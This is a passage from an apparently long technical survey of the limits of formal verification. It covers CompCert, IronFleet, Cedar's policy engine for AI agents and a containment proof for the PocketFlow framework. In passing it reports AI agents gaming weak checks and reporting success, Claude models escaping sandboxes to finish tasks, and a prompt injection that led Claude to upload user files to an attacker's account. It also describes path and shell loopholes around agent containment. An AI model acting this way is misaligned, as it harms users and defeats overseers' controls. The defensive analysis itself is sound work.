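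Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, explain that claims like DARPA's go wrong because a proof cannot show that its model matches the world. For example, these models assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. A "row-hammer" attack changes a cell without writing to it, so it can compromise the computer even though the theorem remains true. In their view, the practical value of a proof is that it moves the remaining doubt onto the assumptions, so reviewers and attackers know where to look. If they are right, bugs in verified software should cluster around the proved part.

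### Random programs against a verified compiler

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) provided an early test of this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and an error in it can mean that a proof about the source code no longer holds for the compiled program. Their program, Csmith, generates random C programs. The C standard leaves the meaning of many programs open, so the same program may give different results under two correct compilers. Csmith therefore avoids 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, so that each program it generates has only one correct result.

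The testers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's version produced a different output from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug. The testers didn't need to know the correct output in advance, but this method would miss an error that all the compilers shared. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

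One of these was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation and optimisation steps preserve a program's meaning. The first error Csmith found was in compiling the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && *x*). The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but the code CompCert generated returned false. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, the unverified part that reads the source code and prepares it for the verified steps.

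Two more bugs came from CompCert's specification of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. The compiler could therefore generate an impossible instruction and still conform to the specification. The developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject such instructions, and it did. The testers also found a handful of crashes.

Testing with Csmith found no wrong translations in CompCert's middle end, which transforms and optimises the program, despite about six years of processor time. Csmith was designed mainly to find middle-end bugs and had found them in every other compiler tested, so this is strong evidence that the proof made a difference. The evidence does not cover features that Csmith could not generate, such as floating-point numbers and recursion. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports partly by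 extending the proof to some of the front-end steps that had failed.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers cooperate over a network, for instance by keeping copies of the same data. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code for hidden assumptions and tried to violate them with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and returned false errors from the operating system. They also checked each system for bugs found in the other two or in unverified systems.

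| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | One request runs as several commands |
| Specification | 2 | The proof accepts a server that repeats requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success after the prover crashes |

The connecting code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, was small but contained several wrong assumptions. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not escape those characters when they appeared in a client's data, so a client could hide extra commands in a single request, much as a prompt injection hides instructions in a document. Verdi also deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its code used a protocol that can drop or duplicate messages,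 so a duplicated old message could overwrite newer data.

Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi and Chapar had no proofs of liveness, so a server that stopped answering violated none of their theorems.

The specification error in IronFleet was harder to see. The servers were supposed to carry out each request exactly once, and they did, but the specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn off the protection against duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. If a payment service relied on such a specification, a programmer could later break that protection, and the service could pay a bill twice without the proof failing. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not count it as a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include this requirement. The other specification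 error was in a Chapar test program, which checked a condition it had just established, so the check could not fail.

The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool. The prover crashed because the package contained incompatible files. The build tool read only the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and missed the next one, which reported the crash. As a result, the tool accepted every program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

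Fonseca and colleagues worked for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing totals, since the unverified systems are larger and have more features. Finding none in the verified protocols is still striking, because protocols are hard to get right.

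### New bugs around verified programs

AI systems now write verified programs and attack them. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a file compression program, in Lean, a programming language and proof tool. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a Claude agent tested the program. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not assume the code was correct. The agent ran 16 automated testers for about 19 hours, feeding the program 105 million inputs.

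It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on. A 156-byte file could specify a size so large that the runtime's arithmetic wrapped around and the runtime reserved far too little memory. Another crafted file could crash lean-zip through its archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. The theorem about compression and decompression covers only files that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it does not apply to these files.

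Proof tools can fail in a more basic way, by displaying an invalid proof as checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a bug that made Lean do this with a bogus proof of that theorem. The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries whose developers use formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. For example, the specification of one encryption method contained a wrong constant.

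In February 2026, after Kobeissi had published the first five vulnerabilities, the libraries' developers wrote in Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that not all of libcrux was verified and that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disputed this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). The disagreement depends partly on what counts as verified code. If a specification is wrong, the code may match it perfectly, or the code may be right and the proof worthless. Either way, users who trust the word "verified" are misled. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) examines the tool that translates the libraries' code into the prover's language. It finds places where the translation changes the meaning, so the proof concerns a program slightly different from the one that runs.

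*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports similar errors in security software that AI agents wrote and proved. The prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, but one encoding routine was correct for only one of the settings it was meant to support, and a routine for deriving keys passed every condition with its elements in the wrong order. In another case an agent got around a weak check and reported success. Protecting the checks from whoever writes the code is therefore more important when the author is an AI.

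*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) deals with faults in the tools by treating the agents, the solvers and the translations as untrusted. A solver must produce a certificate for each answer, and a small verified program checks it, so a bug in the solver cannot make a wrong answer pass. AI agents built these checkers without human code review. Users must still trust the core of the proof tools, the compilers, a few programs that read input, and the specifications. The paper concludes that people should now focus on the specifications.

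### Where to aim tests once a proof exists

More random tests of the proved part are unlikely to find many defects. seL4's developers report no functional correctness defects in verified code since they completed the functional correctness proof in 2009. Over that period they found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, in boot code, and in assumptions about hardware and compilers. They still test the verified code, mostly to learn whether the specification describes what they wanted.

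The code that connects the proved part to its surroundings deserves the most direct attack. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this code, for specifications and for verification tools, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs the team had found. For a payment gate, such tests would deliver the bank's confirmation twice, cut the power after a payment is made but before it is recorded, fill the disk, and put line breaks in a supplier's name. They would not need to test the cap's arithmetic again.

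To test isolation, the owner should give the attacker full control of everything the gate is meant to contain. For an AI agent, that means the agent's process and files, and ideally administrator rights on the machine or virtual machine where it runs. The attacker then tries to reach the payment service without going through the gate. If the attacker can only send the agent misleading emails, the attack may fail because the language model ignores them, which doesn't test the isolation.

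A natural way to test a specification is to break the program deliberately and see whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of a program and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may not require what the missing code did. In IronFleet, the tool rediscovered the gap about repeated requests, but it needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on which function it altered. A programmer who knows the design can choose better what to disable. For the payment gate, they would remove the reservation step and check that the proof fails. Verification tools can be tested in a similar way, by giving them a program that asserts something false and checking that they reject it on the same machines that build the real product.

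The bug counts don't show which of these tests matters most, because they depend on where people looked. Unverified code accounts for 11 of Fonseca's 16 bugs and 9 of Kobeissi's 13, but Fonseca and colleagues say they may have missed bugs elsewhere in the trusted base. An error in a specification is also harder to notice than a server crash, because the proof still passes. The next section covers Cedar, an authorization engine that its developers test against a proved model and that had vulnerabilities in 2026.

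## Proving a model and testing the product against it: the Cedar authorization engine

Cedar is an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what, with an engine that applies them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed it for ordinary applications and now also uses it to control AI agents. Unlike seL4's developers, who proved theorems about the C code that runs, Cedar's developers proved theorems about a small model, wrote the product separately, and test every day whether the two agree.

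### How Cedar decides a request

A Cedar policy permits or forbids requests. It can specify a principal (whoever makes the request), an action, a resource (the thing acted on) and further conditions. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for an online shop under two policies from AWS's May 2026 blog post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. One permits refunds below $500, and the other forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old.

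A policy matches a request if all its conditions are true. Cedar allows the request if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does.

| Refund request | Permit policy | Forbid policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300, order 10 days old | Matches | Does not match | Allow |
| $300, order 120 days old | Matches | Matches | Deny |
| $600, order 10 days old | Does not match | Does not match | Deny |

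Cedar keeps no record between requests, so the limit applies to each refund separately, and ten refunds of $499 would all pass. To cap the total, the shop would have to track the sum itself and pass it to Cedar with each request. The race that broke the payment gate could then occur in the shop's code. AWS has since added rate limits for agents, according to *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, an announcement reposted by HKU SPACE. A limit on the number of requests would slow a series of refunds but not track their total.

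Cedar skips any policy that causes an error when evaluated, for instance because it reads a field that the request lacks. Skipping a permit policy can only make Cedar stricter, but skipping a forbid policy can turn a refusal into an approval. A fail-closed gate refuses actions whenever it is unreachable or returns an error, so Cedar is fail-closed for errors in permit policies but not for errors in forbid policies.

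Suppose the order date is optional and the agent leaves it out. The 90-day policy then causes an error, Cedar skips it, and the refund goes through. Cedar's validator, which checks policies against a schema describing the application's data, would reject this policy until the author added a test that the date is present. But the refund would still go through, because a policy that forbids refunds when "the date is present and more than 90 days ago" does not match a request without a date. To block the refund, the shop has to make the date compulsory and check requests against the schema, or put the date condition in the permit policy.

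### The gate in front of an agent's tools

AgentCore is AWS's platform for running AI agents, and its gateway sits between an agent and the remote tools it calls. Any customer has been able to attach Cedar policies to a gateway since March 2026, when AWS published *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway with policies attached blocks every tool call that no policy permits. When an agent calls a refund tool, for example, Cedar receives the logged-in user as the principal, the tool as the action, and the tool's inputs as context. The gateway also hides from the language model any tool that the current policies would always deny.

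Some of the information Cedar uses comes from the agent itself. A customer's membership tier comes from a login token, which the language model cannot alter, but the model writes the refund tool's inputs, including the amount and the order date. This does no harm for the amount, because the tool pays the same amount that Cedar checked. But a hijacked agent could give a recent date for an old order and get past the 90-day policy, unless the tool looks up the real date.

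The gateway checks only the tool calls that go through it, although AWS calls it "a single checkpoint the LLM can’t circumvent". An agent that also holds a password for the refund service can call that service directly, so complete mediation depends on how the customer sets up the network and the passwords.

In June 2026, AWS extended the policies to include checks for prompt injection and sensitive data, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). These detectors make mistakes, as did the judges that Ray tested, and Cedar's theorems do not cover the detectors.

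### Seven theorems and how two of the proofs work

The model is a program in Lean, the language and proof tool introduced in the last section. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, list seven properties that they proved about it:

- **Forbid overrides permit:** if any forbid policy matches, Cedar denies the request.
- **Default deny:** if no permit policy matches, Cedar denies the request.
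- **Explicit allow:** if Cedar allows a request, some permit policy matched it.
- **Order independence:** neither the order of the policies nor duplicates among them affect the decision.
- **Sound slicing:** Cedar reaches the same decision from the policies it selects as relevant as it would from all of them.
- **Validation soundness:** a policy that the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a user, as long as the data fit the schema.
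- **Termination:** Cedar's functions always finish.

Cedar's decision depends only on the policies, the data and the request. A proof about Cedar therefore has to cover every combination of these, but unlike the proof for the payment gate, it doesn't need induction over the steps of a run.

The proof that forbid overrides permit is short. The model makes one list of the matching forbid policies and another of the matching permit policies. It allows the request if the forbid list is empty and the permit list is not, and otherwise denies it. If a forbid policy matches, the forbid list is not empty, so the model denies the request. This argument works for any policies and any request. The rule follows almost directly from the definition, but the proof is still useful because it fails if a later change to the model breaks the rule.

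An application can have thousands of policies, so Cedar uses slicing to evaluate only those that could matter. Slicing is sound if it never changes the decision. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes an index based on the principal and resource that each policy names. If Alice asks about order 7, Cedar selects policies that name Alice, a group that contains her, or no principal, and that also name order 7, a category that contains it, or no resource. No other policy can match the request, so leaving the rest out cannot change the decision. Slicing made authorization 10 to 18 times faster on average in the paper's tests. A mistake in slicing could be serious, since overlooking one forbid policy might allow what the owner wanted to prevent.

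Validation soundness was the hardest property to prove, and it covers only type errors. A calculation whose result is too large to store still causes an error, so Cedar can skip a forbid policy that passed validation.

All these theorems rely on Lean to reject invalid proofs, but Lean accepted the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Other programs can check Lean's proofs independently, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "cedar"* shows that several of them accept the Cedar proofs. A fault in one checker is therefore unlikely to have hidden a mistake.

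### Why the developers wrote Cedar twice

Lean can translate its programs into C, so the developers could have shipped the model itself. They decided against it because few programmers know Lean and it lacks many useful libraries. Debugging might have meant working through generated C code, and a bug in Lean's compiler could have introduced memory errors. Amazon did take a similar approach with another authorization engine. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon's developers wrote that engine in the verification language Dafny and compiled it to readable Java.

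Another option was to write the product in Rust and prove theorems about the Rust code. In 2024 Disselkoen and colleagues judged that the tools for this were not ready, because they could not handle much of Rust's standard library and would have required an unnatural coding style. The developers of the Unfireable Safety Kernel, which a later section covers, did prove theorems directly about their decision code.

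Cedar's developers therefore wrote the product in Rust by hand and checked it against the model by differential random testing. A program generates a schema, data that fit it, a policy and a request, runs both the Lean model and the Rust engine on them, and compares the results. Any difference means at least one of the two is wrong. Developers who tested compilers this way with Csmith had to treat the majority's result as correct, whereas Cedar's testers can compare against a model with proved properties. The model can still be wrong, as when one disagreement arose because it rejected a valid form of internet address.

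Generating useful inputs takes most of the skill. If the program chose policies, data and requests independently, most policies would refer to things that do not exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error-handling code. Generating the schema first avoids this. The tests reached every line of the code, but the developers found that 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced the share to 9.7%.

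Some parts of the product, such as the parser that reads policy text, have no model. The developers use property-based testing for these parts. For example, they print a random policy as text, parse the text, and check that the result is the original policy.

The tests run every day on each supported version of Cedar. Each test target runs for six hours on four virtual processors, which is enough for millions of inputs in most cases. Disselkoen and colleagues chose six hours arbitrarily, but by the end of a run the tests were reaching little or no new code.

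### What the proofs and the tests found

Disselkoen and colleagues reported these figures in 2024. Sizes are in lines of code, and the last column counts bugs that the random tests missed and that were later found in other ways.

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust product | Bugs found while proving | Bugs found by random tests | Bugs missed by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
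| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Policy parser | None | None | 4,114 | – | 6 | 2 |
| Formatter | None | None | Not listed | – | 2 | 0 |
| Schema parser and programming interface | None | None | Not listed | – | 0 | 3 |

The model was 1,673 lines long, including 244 lines for sets and maps. That was about a tenth of the 15,693 lines of Rust in the three main components. The proofs took 5,714 lines.

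One of the bugs found while writing the proofs could make the validator run forever. Random testing had missed it because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it always finishes, and the developers noticed the bug when they tried to write that proof.

Tests that compared how the two versions evaluate a single policy with complicated conditions found the six bugs in the first row. Four of them involved internet addresses. Another occurred because the two versions measured the length of a text differently, and the developers removed length measurement from the language. Tests of how Cedar combines several simple policies found no bugs.

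The two evaluator bugs that the tests missed matter most to whether the product behaves like the model. In one, the Rust code implemented the operator "in" incorrectly. Policies use this operator to check whether a user belongs to a group, so an error could make a rule such as "forbid interns to issue refunds" fail to match an intern. The product would then allow the refund, even though the theorem that forbid overrides permit would still be true of the model. The developers fixed both bugs before they published Cedar's code.

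Differential testing provides strong evidence that the product matches the model, but it is not a refinement proof. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) presents a rival design that generates machine-checked C code from a less expressive policy language. It concludes that "neither approach eliminates trust; both relocate it". Cedar's approach requires some of that trust to be placed in the test generators.

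### A correct engine with a wrong policy

The seven theorems hold for every set of policies, including bad ones. If the shop's manager types 5,000 instead of 500 as the refund limit, Cedar will correctly approve a refund of $4,000. According to Cedar's security guide, the developers are responsible for evaluating policies correctly, and users are responsible for writing the right ones.

The tool Cedar Analysis can find some mistakes in policies. It translates the policies into logical formulas and passes these to a solver of the kind that VIGIL uses. To check whether a permit policy is vacuous, the solver searches for a request that the policy would permit. If none exists, the policy does nothing. Ray proved that no tool can answer this question for every rule in a language with two counters. Cedar has no counters or loops, and its designers limited its operators so that the question is always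 decidable.

AWS gives four examples of what the tool finds:

- A policy permits refunds to customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum. No customer has two tiers, so it permits nothing. The author meant "or".
- A policy permits a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100. Every order qualifies.
- One policy permits refunds below $100 to Gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 to Gold and Platinum customers. The permit policy has no effect, because the forbid policy overrides it every time.
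- A discount policy excludes limited editions. Its author changes the exclusion to cover limited editions only in orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

To catch the last mistake, the solver looks for a request that the new policies allow and the old ones deny. The tool then reports that the discount rules are more permissive and the refund rules are unchanged. AgentCore runs the analysis when a customer attaches policies to a gateway, and rejects the policies if it finds an error.

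The analysis itself could be wrong. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes Lean proofs that five analyses are sound and complete. For the analysis that checks whether a set of policies denies every request, soundness means that a "yes" is always correct. Completeness means that when the answer is "no", Cedar would allow the request given as a counterexample. The proofs assume the solver is correct and the data are well formed.

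Completeness was difficult because a solver can return impossible examples, such as a category of courses that contains itself. Torlak's framework repairs such an example without changing the parts that the policies depend on. Modelling the framework took 158 hours and the proofs took 505. Once it was in place, modelling and proving the five analyses took one day. AWS runs a Rust version of the analyses and tests it daily against the Lean version. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published.

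The analysis can't determine whether a policy matches what the owner intended. A refund limit of $5,000 is as consistent as one of $500, and although the tool can show that a change permits more, the owner may have intended that. The owner can state some of the intent separately, for example by writing a second policy set that permits only refunds of $500 or more and having the analysis check that no request satisfies both sets. This would catch a $500 limit mistyped as $5,000, unless the owner made the same mistake in both sets. The analysis also can't verify that the order date in a request is true.

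Policies written by a language model especially need this kind of check. AgentCore customers can describe their rules in ordinary English, and a language model translates them into Cedar. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a strict checker tests each draft's syntax, its fit with the schema and whether its conditions contradict each other. These checks would not catch an error like the one in VIGIL's calendar rule, where the translation dropped the word "bulk", because the resulting rule is wrong but consistent.

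### The vulnerabilities of 2026

In mid-2026 Cedar's maintainers fixed four vulnerabilities in software that connects applications to the engine. One was in a package for Express.js, a framework for web servers. The package intercepts each request, matches it to an action, and calls Cedar to check whether the action is allowed. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the package identified the action from the full web address, including the query string (the part after the question mark), which Express ignores when it chooses which code to run.

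If two addresses overlapped, a user could add a query string that made the package match the request to a different action than Express did. Cedar would then approve a harmless action, such as viewing one user's record, while Express carried out a restricted one, such as listing all users. Cedar checked every request and decided correctly about the action it was given, but the package had given it the wrong action. Version 0.3.0 fixed the flaw.

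The other three were in CedarJava, which lets Java programs use the Rust engine. CedarJava sends data to the engine as text, in which reserved labels mark references to users or resources. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) explains that CedarJava did not stop ordinary data from containing these labels. If a policy used data whose labels an attacker could choose, the attacker could make the engine mistake that data for such a reference.

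OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) concerns a function that converts values into policy text without escaping special characters, an error much like the one in Verdi. If an application used this function to build policies from user-supplied text, a user could add conditions that made a permit policy apply to everyone or stopped a forbid policy from ever matching. The engine would then correctly apply a policy that the owner had not written. Cedar's security guide warns against building policies by joining pieces of text and recommends templates instead.

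The last flaw was in a function that compares two identifiers. It reported an identifier as different from itself and equal to an empty value. NVD's *CVE-2026-55771 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, states that this did not affect Cedar's decisions, because the Rust engine makes them. The flaw could affect applications that used the function for their own checks.

All four flaws were outside both the Lean model and the Rust components that the developers compare with it. There seems to be no published advisory about the Rust engine itself. RustSec, a database of vulnerabilities in Rust packages, lists none for Cedar in the last three weeks of November 2026. The lack of advisories is weaker evidence than the daily tests, because a bug as rare as the one in the "in" operator could go unnoticed for a long time.

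Cedar also has a separate implementation in the programming language Go. The security company Aikido reports that some releases of it evaluated certain dates and times incorrectly, which could let access last longer than the owner intended. Aikido also reports that the Go version could mistake ordinary data for a reference, much as CedarJava could. The proofs and tests that Disselkoen and colleagues describe apply to the Lean model and the Rust code, so users of the Go version cannot rely on them.

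Differential testing could also help check the connections between the engine and other software. For the Express.js package, a test could generate random web addresses and compare the action Cedar approves with the code Express runs. For CedarJava, it could send random data from Java, including reserved labels and quotation marks, and check that the engine reads the same values the application sent.

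## A proof that covers every action the AI could choose: the PocketFlow agent framework

Cedar's theorems concern single requests, but *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a statement about an agent's whole run. It studies PocketFlow, a very small framework for building AI agents. An agent framework is the ordinary software that passes a language model's choices to tools and returns the results. In PocketFlow, a developer lays out the agent as a graph. Each node does one job, such as reading a file, and then names an action. The framework follows the arrow with that name to the next node. The paper treats this dispatch loop as the gate.

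The proof covers a version of the loop written in Dafny, the verification language also used for IronFleet. Dafny's compiler translates that version into Python, so the running program is compiler output, unlike Cedar's hand-written engine. The theorem does not apply to the original PocketFlow package, which contains different code.

### An AI that may choose anything

Moon and Varshney represent the AI as a procedure with no body. Its declaration specifies only that it returns an Action, a fixed type with four variants. Because the verifier has no code to inspect, it must assume the procedure could return any value of that type, so the proof has to hold for all of them. Specialists call this "havoc" semantics.

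The framework responds to each action with an event. It reads a file, calls a tool, takes a step, or does nothing because it has refused. The policy permits a read only for a path under the workspace folder, a tool call only for a tool on a list, and a further step only while the agent is below its step limit. Three invariants about the framework's own records follow:

- Every recorded read path begins with the path of the workspace.
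- Every recorded tool call names a tool on the list.
- The step counter never exceeds its limit.

### The theorem and its induction

The proof uses two models. The abstract model is the specification, which describes how the records may change. The concrete model describes the dispatch loop itself. The policy, written Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′), is a test of a single step in which the system is in state *s*, the AI chooses action *a*, the framework produces event *e*, and the system ends in state *s*′. Each model has its own version of the policy. The theorem has two conditions:

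1. **The abstract model is safe.** Whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses, every step of the abstract model obeys the abstract policy.
2. **The concrete model refines the abstract one.** Their starting states correspond. Whenever two states correspond and the concrete model takes a step, the abstract model can take a step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding new state. If that abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the concrete step obeys the concrete policy.

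If both conditions hold, every step of the concrete model obeys its policy, whichever AI chooses the actions.

An induction like the one for the payment gate proves the first condition. The list of read paths starts empty. A step adds a path only if that path begins with the workspace's path, so if every path on the list complies before a step, every path complies after it. The same reasoning works for tool calls and the step counter.

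For the second condition, suppose that the workspace is /work/, a calculator is the only listed tool, and the AI chooses these three actions.

| AI's action | Concrete event | Matching abstract step | Recorded paths afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read /work/plan.txt | File read | Adds the path | /work/plan.txt |
| Read /home/ana/diary.txt | None (refused) | Changes nothing | /work/plan.txt |
| Call the email tool | None (refused) | Changes nothing | /work/plan.txt |

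The proof of the theorem generalises this table to any AI and any run of the concrete model. The starting states correspond, so some abstract step with the same action matches the first concrete step. The states after these steps also correspond, so the same argument applies to the next step, and so on. This builds an abstract run with the same sequence of actions. The first condition covers every sequence of actions, so each abstract step obeys its policy. By the last part of the second condition, each concrete step does too.

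As with the payment gate, the obvious statement is too weak to prove by induction. Moon and Varshney therefore strengthen it with facts about the loop's bookkeeping, such as that the length of its history agrees with the step counter. Dafny checks that the strengthened statement holds at the start and that each step preserves it, then checks the argument that extends this to whole traces.

Every concrete step must match an abstract step, but an abstract step doesn't need a concrete match. If the loop had a debugging option that read any file, no abstract step would match it and the proof would fail. But a loop that refused every action could pass. *MAGS* (Wu, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in 20 robot-arm programs that AI agents rewrote so that Dafny could verify them. All 20 rewritten programs passed independent checks for collisions and for leaving the permitted space,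 but none matched the original program's success at its task. The agents had often removed movements whose safety was hard to prove. When the programs also had to meet a simple definition of success for each task, 11 matched the originals.

### What a more capable AI changes

The theorem represents the AI only as a source of actions. The proof covers every sequence of actions, including any that a better planner or a deceptive AI would choose. It also covers an AI that chooses at random, because each possible outcome of its random choices is a sequence of actions.

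Ciliberto and colleagues also proved a guarantee that holds for every agent, and *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) contains a soundness proof for a monitor that receives arbitrary proposed actions. Moon and Varshney claim to be the first to verify an agent framework deductively, but whether they are depends on what counts as a framework. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), for example, presents machine-checked proofs about a runtime whose rules apply to every program it runs. The runtime's developers also compared it with a formal specification on more than 70,000 random instruction sequences and found no disagreement.

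An AI's capability affects the risk of the whole system, even though it isn't part of the theorem. Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI improves, because it depends on a match between the specification and ordinary code. Installing a better AI model doesn't change that match, but a strong agent may exploit a gap in it that a weak one would never notice. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions. It also reports that Claude models, to finish a task, have escaped a sandbox (an environment that limits which files, programs and network connections the software inside it can reach).

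The policy also covers only actions, their details, events and states, so an agent that lies to its user in a permitted message does not violate it. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation for this reason.

### What the proof takes for granted

The trusted base has these parts:

- the policy for the concrete model
- the definitions of which states and events correspond
- the parser that turns the language model's text into an Action, and the code that delivers the Action to the loop
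- Dafny's verifier and compiler
- complete mediation by the verified loop

The concrete model also omits concurrency, timing and hardware faults, so the theorem does not rule out a race like the one in the payment gate.

The connecting code and the tools deserve particular scrutiny because Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in both when they examined IronFleet and two similar systems. Moon and Varshney follow IronFleet's proof style. According to Dafny's reference manual, programmers must write the connections to outside code by hand.

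Moon and Varshney identify three ways a deployed system can fail. The refinement proof may fail, which Dafny reports. An effect may bypass the modelled events. Finally, the policy may not express what its owner wanted, in which case every proof still succeeds.

The policy's rule about file paths can fall short. Moon and Varshney's Dafny invariant requires only that the text of each path begin with the text of the workspace's path. Anthropic's file server for AI agents once used the same test. A user who gave Claude access to /mnt/finance/data also gave it access to /mnt/finance/data-archived, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a security researcher's account. Version 2025.7.1 fixed the flaw, according to OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025).

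A slash at the end of the workspace's path would prevent that error but not one caused by two dots, which mean "go up one folder" in a path. The path /work/../home/ana/diary.txt begins with /work/, but the operating system opens /home/ana/diary.txt. Unless other code resolves the path first, the framework could read Ana's diary while the invariant remained true.

A stricter rule about the text could reject the dots, but no rule about the text can detect symbolic links, which are entries on the disk that redirect to another file or folder. If /work/notes is a link to the diary, the path doesn't show it. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) records this flaw in the same Anthropic server. Ciliberto and colleagues separate two conditions. Adequacy means that the rule is strong enough for the protection people want, and a rule that allows the dots is too weak. Fidelity means that the system's records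 describe the world correctly. The link violates fidelity because the record appears to show a read inside the workspace when the read was outside it.

*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a more careful gate for coding agents. The gate works out which file the operating system would open and applies its rules to that file's location. Because another program could replace a folder with a link after the check but before the read, the gate opens the checked path one folder at a time and stops if it meets a link. To include this protection in the PocketFlow theorem, Moon and Varshney would have to model the file system or add the path-handling code to the trusted base.

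### When one of the actions is a shell

A shell is a program that runs whatever command it receives. Suppose a developer adds one to the list of permitted tools, and the AI uses it to print /home/ana/diary.txt. The tool is on the list, so the rule about tools holds. The framework records a tool call, not a file read, so the rule about paths holds too. The request is one step, so the agent stays within its step limit. All three invariants remain true even though the agent can do anything the user's account allows.

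Moon and Varshney acknowledge that, with such an action available, the agent is only as contained as the shell. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 77 of 290 reported cases of file misuse by agents to a shell loophole. An extra invariant about the text of commands would not help much, because many different commands can have the same effect.

A narrower action can also permit more than its designer realises. Anthropic describes a case in which its Claude Cowork product could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own. A malicious file contained an attacker's access key and instructions to use that key to upload the user's files. Claude followed the instructions, and the network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved, so the files reached the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude did not break the address rule, and it would not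 have broken a rule about listed tools either, but the address rule did not restrict whose account Claude could use. Anthropic changed the filter so that it accepts only the session's own credentials.

The strength of the theorem therefore depends on how tightly the framework's designer limits what an agent can request. PocketFlow's interface has four variants, and a wider interface would need more cases in the proof. Moon and Varshney name larger frameworks such as LangChain, which has dozens of kinds of action, as the next test. Many coding agents need a shell to do their work, so a narrow interface would make them less useful.

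### Specifications written by language models

Writing the two models and the refinement proof by hand takes expert work. Moon and Varshney instead built a seven-phase pipeline, which is itself a PocketFlow program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification and the proof. When verification fails, the pipeline classifies the failure and may revise the proof file, but not the main theorem.

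A language model that reads the code before writing the specification may simply describe what the code does. If the code lets the agent read any file, the specification would permit that too, and the proof would succeed. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney use an information barrier. The step that writes the safety condition receives only a description of the interface and a fixed template, which people have to trust. A later step receives the code and builds the model around that condition, but cannot weaken it.

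They express the barrier as an equation in which the safety condition carries no information about the implementation, given the template, the interface and the AI model's weights. Because the equation takes the weights as given, it can hold even if Claude learned PocketFlow's code, which has been public since 2024, during training.

Each specification must then pass three checks, or gates in the paper's terms:

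- **Resolution:** the Dafny text must parse and have consistent types within 30 seconds.
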